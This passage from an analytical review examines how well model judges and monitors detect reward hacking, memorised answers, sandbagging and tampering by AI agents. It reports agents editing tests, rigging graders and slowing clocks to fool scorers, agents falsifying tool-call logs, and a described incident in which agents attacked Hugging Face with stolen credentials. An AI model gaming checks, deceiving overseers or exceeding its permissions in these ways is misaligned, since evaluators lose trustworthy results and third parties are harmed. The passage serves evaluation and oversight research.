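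A similar chain connects A with C in the leap-year task. One agent sees only the title of the maintainers' later commit. Another reads the description of their fix, a third reads the code and rewrites it, and a fourth pastes it. Few people would say that the first agent copied the fix or deny that the fourth did, but there is no obvious point in between where copying begins.

Later proposals offer more precise definitions. *Execution traces and reduction sequences* (2023) defines an algorithm as a set of execution traces, so some differently written programs count as the same algorithm. *When are two algorithms the same?* (2025), which reuses the earlier paper's title, introduces a metric that gives a numerical distance between algorithms. A distance can express degrees of similarity, but an evaluator must still choose how much similarity counts as copying. Blass and colleagues made a similar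 point earlier when they compared their problem to clustering, where the best way to group items depends on the decision the groups are meant to serve.

A model judge may not need a general definition. It could check the trajectory against a list of forbidden acts, such as editing the tests or reading commits made after the base commit. This is a strong reply, and it is sufficient for submission D, the edited test. The dependence on purpose even supports it, because an evaluator who knows what a task should measure can set a standard for that task without solving Shore's problem.

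However, a list covers only the acts its writer anticipated. The agent in *Tmax* that imported a cipher's secret key had broken no written rule. Some entries also bring back the question of sameness. For example, *FrogNano* requires the submitted patch to reflect the fix, so someone must still decide whether a patch with different variable names and a rearranged condition does so. Lists therefore work better for forbidden acts than for forbidden uses of information.

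### What a single run can show

Computer security has a precise theory of which rules a monitor can enforce by watching a program. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), considers monitors that follow one run step by step and stop it when it is about to break a policy. One example policy forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. The monitor for this policy needs only two states. It starts in one that allows every action, and the first file read moves it to one that forbids sending.

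Schneider proves that such monitors can enforce only *safety properties*, which require that some definite bad thing never happens. Basin et al. (2012) summarise the requirements roughly as follows: the sequence of actions must be enough to determine whether a run complies, and nothing bad may happen in any initial part of a compliant run. Suppose a policy lets an agent edit a test as long as it later restores the file, and the run may end at any moment. When the agent makes the edit, a monitor cannot determine whether the agent will get the chance to restore the file, so it has to forbid the edit. A judge that reads the trajectory after the run can check whether the agent restored the file.

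A judge that reads the whole trajectory still faces the other requirement, that the actions in the run be enough to decide the question. Schneider gives information flow as an example that fails this requirement, because whether information passes from one variable to another in a given run depends partly on the values they would have in other possible runs.

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) develops a theory for such cases. A *trace property* is a set of permitted runs, and a system satisfies it if each of its runs belongs to the set. A *hyperproperty* is a set of permitted sets of runs, so it can relate one run to another. One example is the requirement that a service's mean response time over all its runs be at most one second. One slow run doesn't violate this requirement, and nobody can tell from that run alone whether the service meets it. Another hyperproperty is *noninterference*,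 a confidentiality policy under which the commands of users with access to secrets have no effect on what other users observe. Checking it requires comparing a run that contains those commands with a run that doesn't.

Two statements about the leap-year task fall on different sides of this division. "The agent never opened the later commit" is a trace property, and a judge with a complete record can check it by searching the commands. "The agent's answer did not depend on the later commit" is a hyperproperty. For a deterministic agent, it requires that any two runs *r* and *r′* that start alike except for the content of that commit end with the same submission:

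submission(*r*) = submission(*r′*)

To see why one record isn't enough, imagine two agents that behave identically when the commit is present:

| | Run with the commit | Run without the commit | Did the answer depend on the commit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent X | Opens the commit, then submits the full rule | Submits the full rule | No |
| Agent Y | Opens the commit, then submits the full rule | Submits a rule that is wrong for 2000 | Yes |

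The records of the runs with the commit are identical, so a judge that reads only these must give both agents the same verdict, and it will be wrong about one of them. The runs without the commit distinguish the agents. Clarkson and Schneider call a hyperproperty *k-safety* if at most k runs are enough to demonstrate any violation, and they prove that checking one reduces to checking an ordinary safety property of k copies of the system running side by side. For the deterministic leap-year agent, k is 2, so one pair of runs with different submissions is enough to prove that the submission depends on the commit. A pair with the same submission doesn't rule out dependence, because the agent might respond to some other version of the commit.

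Language models usually generate text partly at random, so two runs may end differently even if nothing in the repository has changed. An evaluator must control this randomness or compare success rates over many runs. If an agent passes 90% of runs with the commit and 60% without it, the commit raises its success rate by 30 percentage points. These rates do not show which of its successes needed the commit.

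Researchers do make such comparisons. Anthropic, for example, reran the BrowseComp problems with the leaks blocked. Freiberg (2026), in *Long runs of integers with small prime factors and the divisor function*, gives an example from mathematics. Claude Fable 5.1 produced the core argument for a new lower bound in number theory, and Freiberg checked it. He published the records of two sessions, one with a preprint he supplied and one without. The session without the preprint is evidence that the model didn't need it, but a single repetition cannot show what role it played in the original session. Evaluators can also compare runs systematically by giving agents altered copies of a task.

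### Banning access instead

If an evaluator has only one run, the easiest remedy is to forbid opening the commit instead of asking whether the result depended on it. Schneider notes that monitors said to prevent information flow likewise enforce a stricter policy, which rules out the flow but may also forbid harmless runs. In the extreme case, a policy could prevent every leak by permitting no runs.

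The invented leap-year example, with 80 honest attempts, 20 shortcuts and a judge that assesses the method, can illustrate the drawback. Suppose all 20 shortcuts relied on the maintainers' fix. Of those agents, 18 opened the commit and 2 found the same code in a newer copy of the library on the machine. Suppose also that 12 honest agents opened the commit but would have submitted the same code without it.

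| Basis for flagging an attempt | False acceptances | False rejections |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's assessment of the method | 5 of 20 (25%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |
| Any access to the commit | 2 of 20 (10%) | 12 of 80 (15%) |

The ban catches more shortcuts but rejects three times as many honest attempts. It is also easier to apply, and two reviewers with the same complete log should agree on whether an agent broke it. If the instructions state the ban, an agent that opens the commit breaks a rule regardless of what it learns. The 12 flags then correctly identify disobedience, but they don't show whether those agents could fix the bug.

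### Answers memorised in training

A ban on file access cannot stop an agent from using an answer it has memorized. Suppose the maintainers' fix was in a model's training data, and the model reproduces it from memory. It may read the same files as the agent behind submission A, run the same commands and submit the same code. The trajectory would then show no trace of the shortcut, because the model was trained on the answer before the run began.

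Models do memorise benchmark answers. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5 questioned three other models for up to 15 turns to find out what they remembered of the benchmark's tasks. Each model reproduced a reference fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash produced the corrected pattern for valid usernames and the line numbers of the change.

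Recall occasionally appears in a model's written reasoning. OpenAI describes a task whose tests required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the problem statement did not explicitly request. While solving it, GPT-5.2 wrote that this parameter might have been added around Django 4.1 or 4.2. But written reasoning is not a reliable record of how a model reached its answer. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), which studies grade-school mathematics, points out that a model may need its written steps to get the right answer even when the derivation in those steps is wrong.

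A model that can recall an answer may not have used it, since it may also be able to work the answer out. Evaluators sometimes compare a submission with the published answer, but resemblance is ambiguous evidence. *PatchBench* (2026) describes a security fix by the coding agent Codex that has the same check, location, control flow and return value as the developers' fix. The error messages and a loop bound differ, and the agent added a comment, so an ordinary text comparison understates the similarity. *SWE Atlas* (2026) found little sign of word-for-word copying in successful refactoring patches. On a scale from 0 to 1, the mean similarity between their added lines and the reference was 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.35 for GPT-5.4. The paper acknowledges that this doesn't rule out memorisation. A close match doesn't prove copying either, since two programmers may well repair a small bug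 in the same way.

A model judge can find some evidence of recall by searching trajectories for implementation details that the agent was not given. *ReproBAIT* (2026) used such a judge on agents asked to rebuild biological AI tools from a research paper or only its abstract. Of 72 attempts, the judge marked 7 as clear evidence of recall and 17 as suggestive. One tool accounted for 17 of these 24 flags. The judge flagged slightly more attempts with the full paper (14 of 36) than with only the abstract (10 of 36). *ReproBAIT* suggests that agents were drawing on details in the text they had received, so some of the flags may not reflect recall from training.

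A direct test of memorisation would compare training runs. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) defines the memorisation of a document x as a difference between two averages:

mem(x) = average performance on x of models trained with x − average performance on x of models trained without x

To estimate it, experimenters train many models on random subsets of the data and sort them by whether their subset contained x. This again compares sets of runs, but each run now includes training a model. Training many copies of a leading model to examine one benchmark answer is not practical. Even if it were, the result would be an average over models and would not show whether a particular attempt relied on memory.

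Not all recall is a shortcut. The agent behind submission A almost certainly knew the Gregorian rule from its training, as a human programmer would from school, and a test of debugging permits this knowledge. Remembering how these maintainers repaired this function is a shortcut, because nobody could remember the fix for a bug that is still open. Knowledge of similar bugs in similar libraries falls between these cases, and without a criterion for "the same method" it is difficult to say how much of it counts as legitimate experience.

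### When the derivation is the output

Machine-checked proofs avoid part of the problem. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a user submits a formal statement and a derivation, and a program verifies each step by fixed rules. The derivation is the output, so checking the output also checks the reasoning from premises to conclusion. For example, a table of answers for four dates would not pass as a proof of a claim about all dates. This kind of checking is consistent with Rice's theorem, because the checker only has to verify the proof it receives and doesn't have to decide whether every statement is true.

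Requiring a proof that the function follows the Gregorian rule for every date would exclude submissions B and D, but a proof for A would apply equally to C, whose code is identical. When a task asks for a proof of a theorem and accepts any valid one, a proof checker can verify everything the task requires of the argument. The checker does not examine how the model found the proof, which matters if the task is meant to measure whether a model can discover one.

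The checker also cannot determine whether the formal statement expresses the intended claim. In one example from *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026), a small model had to formalise a claim about a general degree, but its Lean version covered only degree 5. The file still compiled. A model judge detected the substitution because the small model's reasoning stated that the simplification distorted the claim. In another example, the judge did not detect that a formalisation was too specific.

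*Beyond Correctness* (Porto, 2026) considers where proofs come from. In the second batch of First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on unpublished research problems, systems solved several problems by translating an existing proof from the literature. They kept its terminology and notation line by line and did not cite it. A proof assistant would accept such a proof if every step were valid. Porto's system looks for earlier versions of a theorem and can measure how much two proofs rely on the same premises, but its experiments on real papers used only the theorems' statements, so they did not test the comparison of proofs.

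It is as hard to define when two proofs are the same as when two algorithms are. Blass and colleagues note that renaming variables leaves a proof unchanged, and that an elementary proof in number theory differs from an analytic one, but that many cases in between are unclear. A finished proof can contain hints of its origin. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compared which earlier results different proofs cite, and found nearly twice as much similarity among AI runs as between AI and human proofs. This pattern may help identify an AI-written proof, but not show whether the AI discovered the proof or adapted one it had seen.

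For this reason, mathematicians still search the literature after a computer has verified a proof. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that after the AI system Aristotle produced a proof, a contributor to the Erdős problems forum with a record of finding earlier solutions looked for one and found none. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) gives counts from a public register of AI work on Erdős's problems. Among entries without significant human involvement, 57 or 61 have no known comparable literature, while for another 24 or 25, people found such literature only after the AI's work. So people later found comparable work in about three in ten of the cases that had at first seemed new. The AI may have rediscovered those results independently, but the proofs alone cannot show whether it did.

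### Certainty and average accuracy

These results concern certainty, or correctness in every possible case, and a judge can be right about most attempts without meeting either standard. Suppose that 100 attempts leave identical evidence and 95 of them are honest. A judge that accepts them all is right 95% of the time, even though the evidence cannot show whether any particular attempt was honest. It also accepts all five shortcuts, so its false acceptance rate within this group is 100%.

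The same reasoning gives the lowest error rate that any judge could achieve. Let q(e) be the share of shortcuts among attempts with evidence e. The best possible judge accepts these attempts if q(e) is below one half and rejects them if it is above. Its error rate on them is min(q(e), 1 − q(e)), and the average of this over all attempts is the minimum error rate. This minimum is close to zero if agents almost always leave a telltale command when they take a shortcut, but it may be much higher if many of them rely on memorised fixes. q(e) depends on how agents behave and what the judge can see, so the theorems do not determine it.

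## What does a model judge need to see?

The lowest error rate a model judge can reach depends on its evidence, and people choose most of that evidence. The programmers who wrote the agent's tools decided what those tools would output. The evaluator then decides which parts of a trajectory to give the judge, and software turns them into text.

### One judgement, step by step

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) describes a typical judge prompt. It has five parts:

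1. a general description of reward hacking
2. a paragraph on how this environment's grader works, which omits the particular loophole
3. a list of behaviours that manipulate an evaluation
4. a scale from 0 to 10, with descriptions that fix what the numbers mean
5. the task and the agent's response

The judge returns a single whole number.

For the leap-year task, the last part could include the bug report and any rules, the code changes, the tool calls with their outputs, the agent's written reasoning, and its closing message to the user. These sources differ in reliability. The evaluator writes the rules, and the environment normally records the code changes and tool outputs, but the agent writes its own reasoning and closing message, so those are closer to testimony.

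The judge gives its assessment as a score on a scale. An evaluator might define 0 as no sign of a shortcut, 5 as suspicious conduct with a plausible innocent explanation, and 10 as clear proof. Suppose the judge gives A a score of 1, B a 9, C a 6 and D a 10. A threshold then turns each score into a verdict. If the evaluator flags scores of 5 and above, C is flagged, but with a threshold of 7 it is accepted, even though the judge's assessment is the same. Evaluators often score a set of honest attempts and set the threshold so that only a small share of them, such as 5%, are flagged. The right threshold may differ between environments.

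Different evidence decides each of the four cases:

| Submission | Deciding evidence | What the judge must also know |
|---|---|---|
| A, honest fix | A list of commands, none of which opens the later commit | That the list is complete |
| B, table of tested dates | The submitted code | That the function must work for other dates |
| C, copied fix | The command that opened the later commit, and its output | That the commit came after the base commit |
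| D, edited test | The change to the expected answer for 1900 | The original test, or the fact that 1900 was not a leap year |

A judge can't decide any of the four cases from the closing message, because all four agents could truthfully write that the tests now pass. The argument for A depends on something being absent from the record, which is weak evidence if the record could be missing a command.

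*BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes a real counterpart to C. An agent had to work out which billing records belonged to the same customer. It downloaded the hidden answers from a public repository, converted them to the required format and received full marks. The download appears in the agent's commands, but it was a shortcut only if the file was off limits. *BenchShield* therefore lets the task's author list forbidden resources and write the question a reviewer should answer, which here is whether the agent inferred the groups or copied them.

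A judge sometimes needs to see more than the agent's commands. In another of their cases, the submitted program tampered with the evaluation only when the grader ran it, after the agent's last command. The decisive evidence was in the code and its earlier drafts. In one draft, the agent had fixed a bug in the tampering code, which made an accident implausible.

### Where the standard comes from

A judge also needs a standard to compare the evidence with. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, reviewed 83 studies in which a language model writes a test oracle or acts as one. For each, they asked what someone would point to when defending a verdict. Calling a system a "model judge" doesn't answer this question, since the same model may rely on a written requirement or on something it learned in training. Their running example is also a leap-year function, and they distinguish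 seven sources:

| Source of the standard | What a verdict on the year 1900 would rest on | Studies with this main source |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | A written rule about century years | 35 |
| Implementation | What the current code or its existing tests do | 17 |
| The model's own knowledge | What the model learned about calendars in training | 17 |
| A person's criteria | A rubric or decision made for this judgement | 7 |
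| A separate implementation | Another calendar program's answer | 5 |
| An earlier version | What the function returned before a change | 2 |
| Implicit signals | Whether the function crashes | 0 |

A standard drawn from the code under review is circular. If a judge infers the intended behaviour from the original date function, it will conclude that every fourth year is a leap year and find no bug. Mughal and Bilal note that such an oracle can catch later changes but not an existing fault. In the extreme case, the standard just describes what the submission does, so every submission meets it. In D, the agent wrote the standard itself by editing the test file, so a judge that treats that file as the requirement will find that the function returns the required answer.

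In 16 of the 83 studies, the model itself gives the verdict, and none of these uses the implementation as its main source. But a judge of methods can still reason in the same circular way if it accepts the agent's justification. Suppose the agent behind C writes that a repository's history is part of the repository, so reading it is normal engineering. If the judge adopts this as its rule, it will find C legitimate. The standard has to come from outside the attempt, for example from the evaluator's rules or the test file as it stood at the base commit.

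Outside sources have weaknesses too. The maintainers' fix helps a judge recognise B as incomplete, but C matches the fix perfectly, and an unusual honest repair may not match it. The judge's own knowledge covers the Gregorian rule, which is public, but not whether this evaluator permits agents to read old commits. Mughal and Bilal argue that a verdict based only on the model's knowledge can be wrong without any sign of it. Their argument is conceptual, not a measured error rate, and they acknowledge that a defective specification can be a worse guide than a well-tested program.

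### What the agent's reasoning contributes

Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Wrench*, tested how much a judge depends on the agent's commentary. They collected 331 command-line tasks with loopholes and instructed three models to look for ways to pass without solving the task as intended. This produced 3,632 shortcut trajectories, which they compared with 2,352 honest ones. GPT-5.4 gave each trajectory a suspicion score between 0 and 1. The judge scored the shortcuts in three versions:

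| Version of the shortcut trajectories | Mean suspicion score | Share detected at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.96 | 82% |
| Commentary rewritten to remove mentions of hacking | 0.91 | 62% |
| Commentary removed, leaving tool calls and outputs | 0.82 | 44% |

Honest attempts scored 0.18 on average, so even the shortcuts without commentary looked far more suspicious than typical honest work. The detection rate is still only 44% because the threshold depends on the most suspicious-looking honest attempts, and keeping false alarms at 5% puts it above the scores of more than half of these shortcuts.

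The drop from 82% to 44% overstates the contribution of reasoning. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) points out that the original trajectories include the prompt that told the agent to hack, while the other versions don't. The fairer comparison is therefore between 62% and 44%. Even the rewritten versions contain traces of the prompt, since a screening process flagged 1,246 of the 3,632 for references to the agent's assignment. The honest attempts have the same mean score in all three comparisons, which suggests that they kept their commentary throughout. If so, the experiment doesn't show how many false alarms the judge would raise on honest attempts without commentary.

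Belenky and colleagues also trained a small detector. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it caught 83% of shortcuts with the commentary but only 9% when they removed it. A version they trained without commentary caught 23%, so the commands carry some information. This version tended to catch agents that had inspected the grader's files. The shortcuts it missed consisted mostly of listing, reading and searching files, which honest agents also do. The command in C that opens a commit would be similarly easy to overlook.

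Seeing an agent's reasoning can also make a judge less accurate. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) rewrote only the reasoning in 800 trajectories of web tasks and left the actions and observations unchanged. This raised judges' false positive rates by up to 90%, and invented signs of progress had a larger effect than changes of style. Longer deliberation by the judges and warnings in their prompts reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

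An admission and a denial therefore deserve different weight. If an agent writes that it will copy the maintainers' fix and then opens the commit, that statement explains the action. A claim to have derived the rule independently is weak evidence, because the agents behind A and C could both make it. An admission without a matching action isn't proof either, since an agent may consider a shortcut and decide against it.

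### When the record leaves something out

Tool outputs can be misleading even when the tool works correctly, though they seem more reliable than an agent's prose. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) studied a research assistant for a historical archive in New York. One of its search tools returned at most 20 documents. The archive had 4,772 matches for the year 1920, but the tool's report began "Found 20 document(s)" and did not mention the rest.

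Jeffries wrote false answers, such as that the archive contained exactly 20 documents from 1920, and had three models judge whether the tool's output supported them. Each model judged the same answers twice, once with an incomplete report and once with a clear one. There were ten answers for each kind of omission, and so 30 verdicts per cell:

| What the incomplete report omitted | False answers accepted with the incomplete report | With the clear report |
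|---|---|---|
| The limit on how much text the tool searched | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| The total number of matches | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| That a page number was an estimate | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Which of two numbering systems an identifier came from | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |

The judges were not simply careless, because the incomplete reports gave them little reason to object. A further experiment separated the evidence from the question. It used 46 false answers that agents had actually written, with two judges for each, for a total of 92 verdicts:

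| Question to the judge | False answers accepted with the tool's output only | With the missing facts added |
|---|---|---|
| Is the answer supported? | 88 of 92 | 56 of 92 |
| Is the answer correct? | 90 of 92 | 0 of 92 |

The judges rejected all the false answers only when they had both the missing facts and the right question. These experiments tested factual claims, not shortcuts, but the same problem can arise in D. If the test runner prints "4 passed" and the record omits the edit to the test file, a judge will correctly find that the output supports the agent's claim. To reach the right verdict, the judge needs to see the edit and be asked about the method.

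An evaluator's own software can also remove evidence. *Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examines a system that converted 30 agent runs into text for a judge, with one wrong step and one correct step from each run. The software copied the agents' messages but not the field that held their tool calls. Since agents often act without writing a message, 53 of the 60 steps were blank. Two checking programs still reported no problems. The files also matched their hashes, short codes that change if a file changes, because they had been incomplete from the start.

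The judges' verdicts did not expose the fault. When the text ended at the blank step, Claude Opus 5 abstained at least once on every such step. Four other judges sometimes abstained, but each also flagged 7 to 20 of the 26 blank wrong steps and 7 to 22 of the 27 blank correct ones. After Xia and colleagues restored the tool calls, Opus 5's flags on the 30 wrong steps rose from 2 to 20, and GPT-5.6 Luna's flags on correct steps fell from 23 to 7. In the leap-year task, this fault would delete the command that opened the later commit and could make the record of C look like that of A.

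Xia and colleagues propose four requirements for what they call *input assurance*, evidence that the judge's input contains what the evaluation requires. An evaluator can test each one without running the judge:

| Requirement | Test |
|---|---|
| Necessary content survives the conversion to text | Convert a step that consists only of a tool call, and compare it with the source |
| The checking programs cover every rule | Break each rule on purpose and see whether they object |
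| A failed check stops the process | Make a check fail, then try to continue |
| The judge reads exactly what passed the checks | Change a file after the check and see whether it reaches the judge |

The system failed all four. For example, both checking programs accepted a tool result that belonged to no tool call. Three added controls stopped 18 of 19 planted faults, and the remaining one was harmless. However, Xia and colleagues chose this system because they already knew about the missing calls, and they designed the faults knowing its code, so the controls may work less well elsewhere.

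Even a complete transcript omits what happens outside the agent's view, such as which files the grader read. Zheng and colleagues gave a model the task, the trajectory and the outcome for a sample of runs. The model classified only 36% correctly, missing 65% of the reward hacking and flagging 62.5% of the honest runs. Their own system, which also had records from the evaluation's infrastructure, was right in 96% of the runs it judged and abstained on 18 of 144. The gap probably exaggerates the value of these records, because the two figures come from different sets of runs and 34 of the 144 simply executed the task's reference solution. The model's 36% is also worse than guessing, so besides lacking information, the transcripts must have contained cues that misled it.

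### Records too long for a person to read

A person who reads the trajectory can catch many of these problems, but some records are too long for a person to read. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. About 1,200 agents that should have worked in isolation communicated through an improvised message board, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes how three researchers tried to establish what happened.

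The researchers had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens (word fragments) long. Semafor compared the volume of text to 10,000 novels. The researchers delegated most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which used roughly $400,000 in computing credits. The agents wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis, which was itself hard to check.

According to METR, these AI analysts often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reviewing. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, under a harmless-sounding description. The AI analyst's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. Another AI analyst then suggested that the account might have overstated the concern, partly because the agent had approval from the message board. That approval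 came from other agents on the board, so the analyst was judging the agents' conduct by their own standards.

The analysts also made simpler mistakes. One overlooked a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. METR found no specific lie, but it could not rule out deliberate deception because GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models involved in the attack. In METR's view, a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but nobody could have read the material in six days.

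Agents had falsified some tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts, so the log showed a different command from the one that ran. METR found only small and obvious trials of this technique, but a judge can treat tool calls as a record of events only if the agent cannot alter them.

A follow-up benchmark tested how much AI investigators find. It used another message board, which OpenAI agents had set up on a German wiki and human researchers had already investigated. Twelve models received the logs and wrote reports of up to 3,000 words, and the best covered about half of the 38 findings from the human report. More time usually helped, with GPT-5.6 Sol's overall score rising from 29% with ten minutes to 49% with two hours. OpenAI's models were less likely than others to conclude that the agents came from an AI company's internal systems, but this was also true when the logs pointed to Anthropic,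 so it isn't evidence of loyalty to their developer.

These scores partly measure what a model selects for its report. GPT-6 Astra's coverage rose by six percentage points when it could write 5,000 words. The logs contained wiki pages and server records but not the agents' transcripts, so the benchmark provides little evidence about whether an investigator would adopt an agent's viewpoint.

AI auditors do better when they only have to label individual transcripts. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, report that the best auditors caught nearly all reward hacking at a 5% false alarm rate. However, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 refused to label the transcripts. An evaluator who counts a refusal as "no shortcut found" would accept every attempt the judge refused to label.

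## How often do model judges accept shortcuts or reject honest work?

To measure a judge's errors, researchers need attempts that they already know to be honest or not. They can have people review attempts, design tasks that no agent can pass honestly, or stage shortcuts. Judges miss anywhere from almost none of the shortcuts to more than half, and much of this variation comes from differences between the test sets. Several of the judges are more than a year old, so their error rates may not apply to current ones.

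### Programming contests

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) tested coding agents on 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. Each agent had ten minutes and a folder with the problem, most of its test cases and the script that runs them, all of which it could edit. Nine problems were ambiguous because their tests contradicted the problem statement or accepted only one of several correct answers. An honest solution could pass the tests for the other 145.

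The judges read the problem statement and the agent's final code, but not the trajectory. They had to distinguish reward hacking, such as writing the tested answers into the code, from *heuristic solutions*, which handle many inputs without solving the general problem. Such a solution might try every possibility for small inputs and always answer 0 for large ones. Gabor and colleagues reviewed every attempt that a judge or another detector flagged. The table shows each judge's errors on 308 attempts, half by OpenAI's Codex and half by Anthropic's Claude Code.

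| Judge | Clear problems: honest work flagged | Clear problems: hacks missed | Ambiguous problems: honest work flagged | Ambiguous problems: hacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o (each) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Across all problems, GPT-5 had a false acceptance rate of 16.7% and a false rejection rate of 1%. Both hacks it missed came from a problem with an incorrect test case. The agent's code satisfied that test instead of the problem statement, which could look like an honest mistake to a judge that had not seen the tests.

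The false acceptance rates are based on very few hacks. The paper reports 12 in the 308 attempts, although its breakdown by category adds up to 11, and only four of the hacks were on clear problems. A judge that misses half of all such hacks would still have a one-in-sixteen chance of catching all four. The low false rejection rate has better support, because almost 300 attempts contained no hack. Contest problems are probably also easy to judge, as Gabor and colleagues acknowledge, because the whole solution is one short file.

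### Larger code bases

For *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoided the need for human labels by creating tasks that no honest solution should pass. They took tasks from LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench Verified and had a model change the tests to contradict the task description. In the leap-year task, the bug report might still ask for the Gregorian rule while the test file expects 29 February 1900. Submissions A and C would then fail, but a submission that looked up the tested dates in a table or edited the test file would pass. Zhong and colleagues told agents to follow the description over the tests and not to edit the tests, so they counted every pass as cheating.

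GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one changed expected value and 54% of those with two contradictory assertions. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 then judged passing attempts by various agents, using the same prompt for both benchmarks. On LiveCodeBench, the judges caught 86–89% of the cheating. On SWE-bench, where a solution can involve many files, Sonnet 4 caught 42–50% and Opus 4 caught 57–65%.

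Some of the missed attempts included a plausible excuse. In one task, an agent had to replace two deprecated option names with current ones in Django's MySQL database connection. The altered test required the deprecated name to take precedence if a user supplied both. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that did this and justified it as backward compatibility. Opus 4, as the judge, accepted the explanation because the code supported both names, but missed that preferring the deprecated name was the opposite of what the task required.

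Gabor and colleagues object that many of the hacks in this benchmark correct a wrong test, which a developer might welcome. On that view, accepting such an edit is defensible as good engineering. It is still an error by the evaluator's standard, because the instructions explicitly prohibited changes to the tests. The objection also hardly applies to the Django case, where the agent changed the program to satisfy a wrong test.

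### METR's transcripts and a rerun with newer judges

Both benchmarks deliberately made cheating easy or necessary. In October 2025, METR released MALT, a set of 10,919 transcripts from the software and research tasks METR uses to evaluate models. It contains 103 cases of reward hacking by agents that were not told to cheat. In one, an agent that had to speed up a fine-tuning script linked to the original model and presented it as the newly trained one. Human reviewers confirmed all 103 cases and also confirmed that 1,014 other transcripts were benign.

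METR's judges read each transcript in pieces, with the first five messages repeated as context, and gave a score from 0 to 10. The best judge, GPT-5, caught 87% of the reward hacking at a false rejection rate of 5%. METR chose 5% because its staff could review roughly that many false alarms during an evaluation. Hiding the agents' written reasoning from the judges made little difference, but this is weak evidence because few of the hacks in MALT had visible reasoning. In Bercovich and colleagues' experiment, removing the commentary reduced detection considerably.

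The judges missed some blatant shortcuts. One agent was supposed to make a program run faster, but instead it replaced the computer's clock function with one that ran a thousand times too slowly. In a code comment, the agent described this as shrinking "the notion of time seen by the scorer". The judge, o4-mini, gave the attempt a score of 0 and wrote that the agent had improved the program without "mocking timers". The judges also rarely gave scores between 0 and 10, so adjusting the threshold would change few verdicts.

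MALT also covers *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. METR found no natural examples of the most serious kinds, so it instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to produce them and then removed mentions of the instructions from the model's reasoning. The best judge caught 78% of the sandbagging with a 5% false alarm rate.

In October 2026, Hall and Thompson repeated METR's tests with GPT-5, GPT-5 nano and three newer judges: GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. At a 5% false alarm rate, the strongest judges caught nearly all of the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. In one case that every judge recognised, OpenAI's o3 had to build a system for solving contest problems in the programming language Rust. It found that its code shared a software library with the grader and changed the scoring function so that every submission passed. It wrote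 in its reasoning that the official scorer would now treat every submission as correct. The judges missed some trickier cases.

The improvement may not be due to newer models. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news summary that appears to describe the same study, gives a detection rate of 98% for GPT-5. GPT-5 was also METR's best judge a year earlier, when it caught 87% of hacks. If both figures are right, something other than the choice of model must explain the difference. It may be the sample, because METR published only the transcripts of tasks that were already public. Chance could also contribute, since a rate of 87% measured on about a hundred hacks has a margin of error of six or seven percentage points.

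Hall and Thompson conclude that the judges they tested are useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but not for catching nearly every instance, because the stricter thresholds needed for that produce too many false alarms. They kept METR's prompt to make the results comparable, and a better prompt might reduce the errors.

### Staged shortcuts and the F1 score

Judges did much worse on TRACE (January 2026), a benchmark that Deshpande and colleagues based on their classification of 54 reward hacks. It consists of 517 coding conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5, 268 with a reward hack and 249 without. Three software engineers reviewed the generated conversations and rejected about a fifth. The best judge, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it read the conversations one at a time and 63% when it read them in groups.

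Deshpande and colleagues call this score a detection rate, but it is an F1 score, which combines two quantities. *Precision* is the share of flagged attempts that really are hacks, and *recall* is the share of hacks that the judge flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

TRACE uses the *macro* F1, the average of the F1 scores for recognising hacks and for recognising honest attempts. Very different judges can get the same score, as the invented judges below show for a set with TRACE's mix of 268 hacks and 249 honest attempts.

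| Invented judge | Hacks caught | Honest attempts flagged | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags about one hack in three and nothing else | 35% | 0% | 63% |
| Makes both kinds of error equally often | 63% | 37% | 63% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Flags one hack in eight and nothing else | 12.5% | 0% | 45% |

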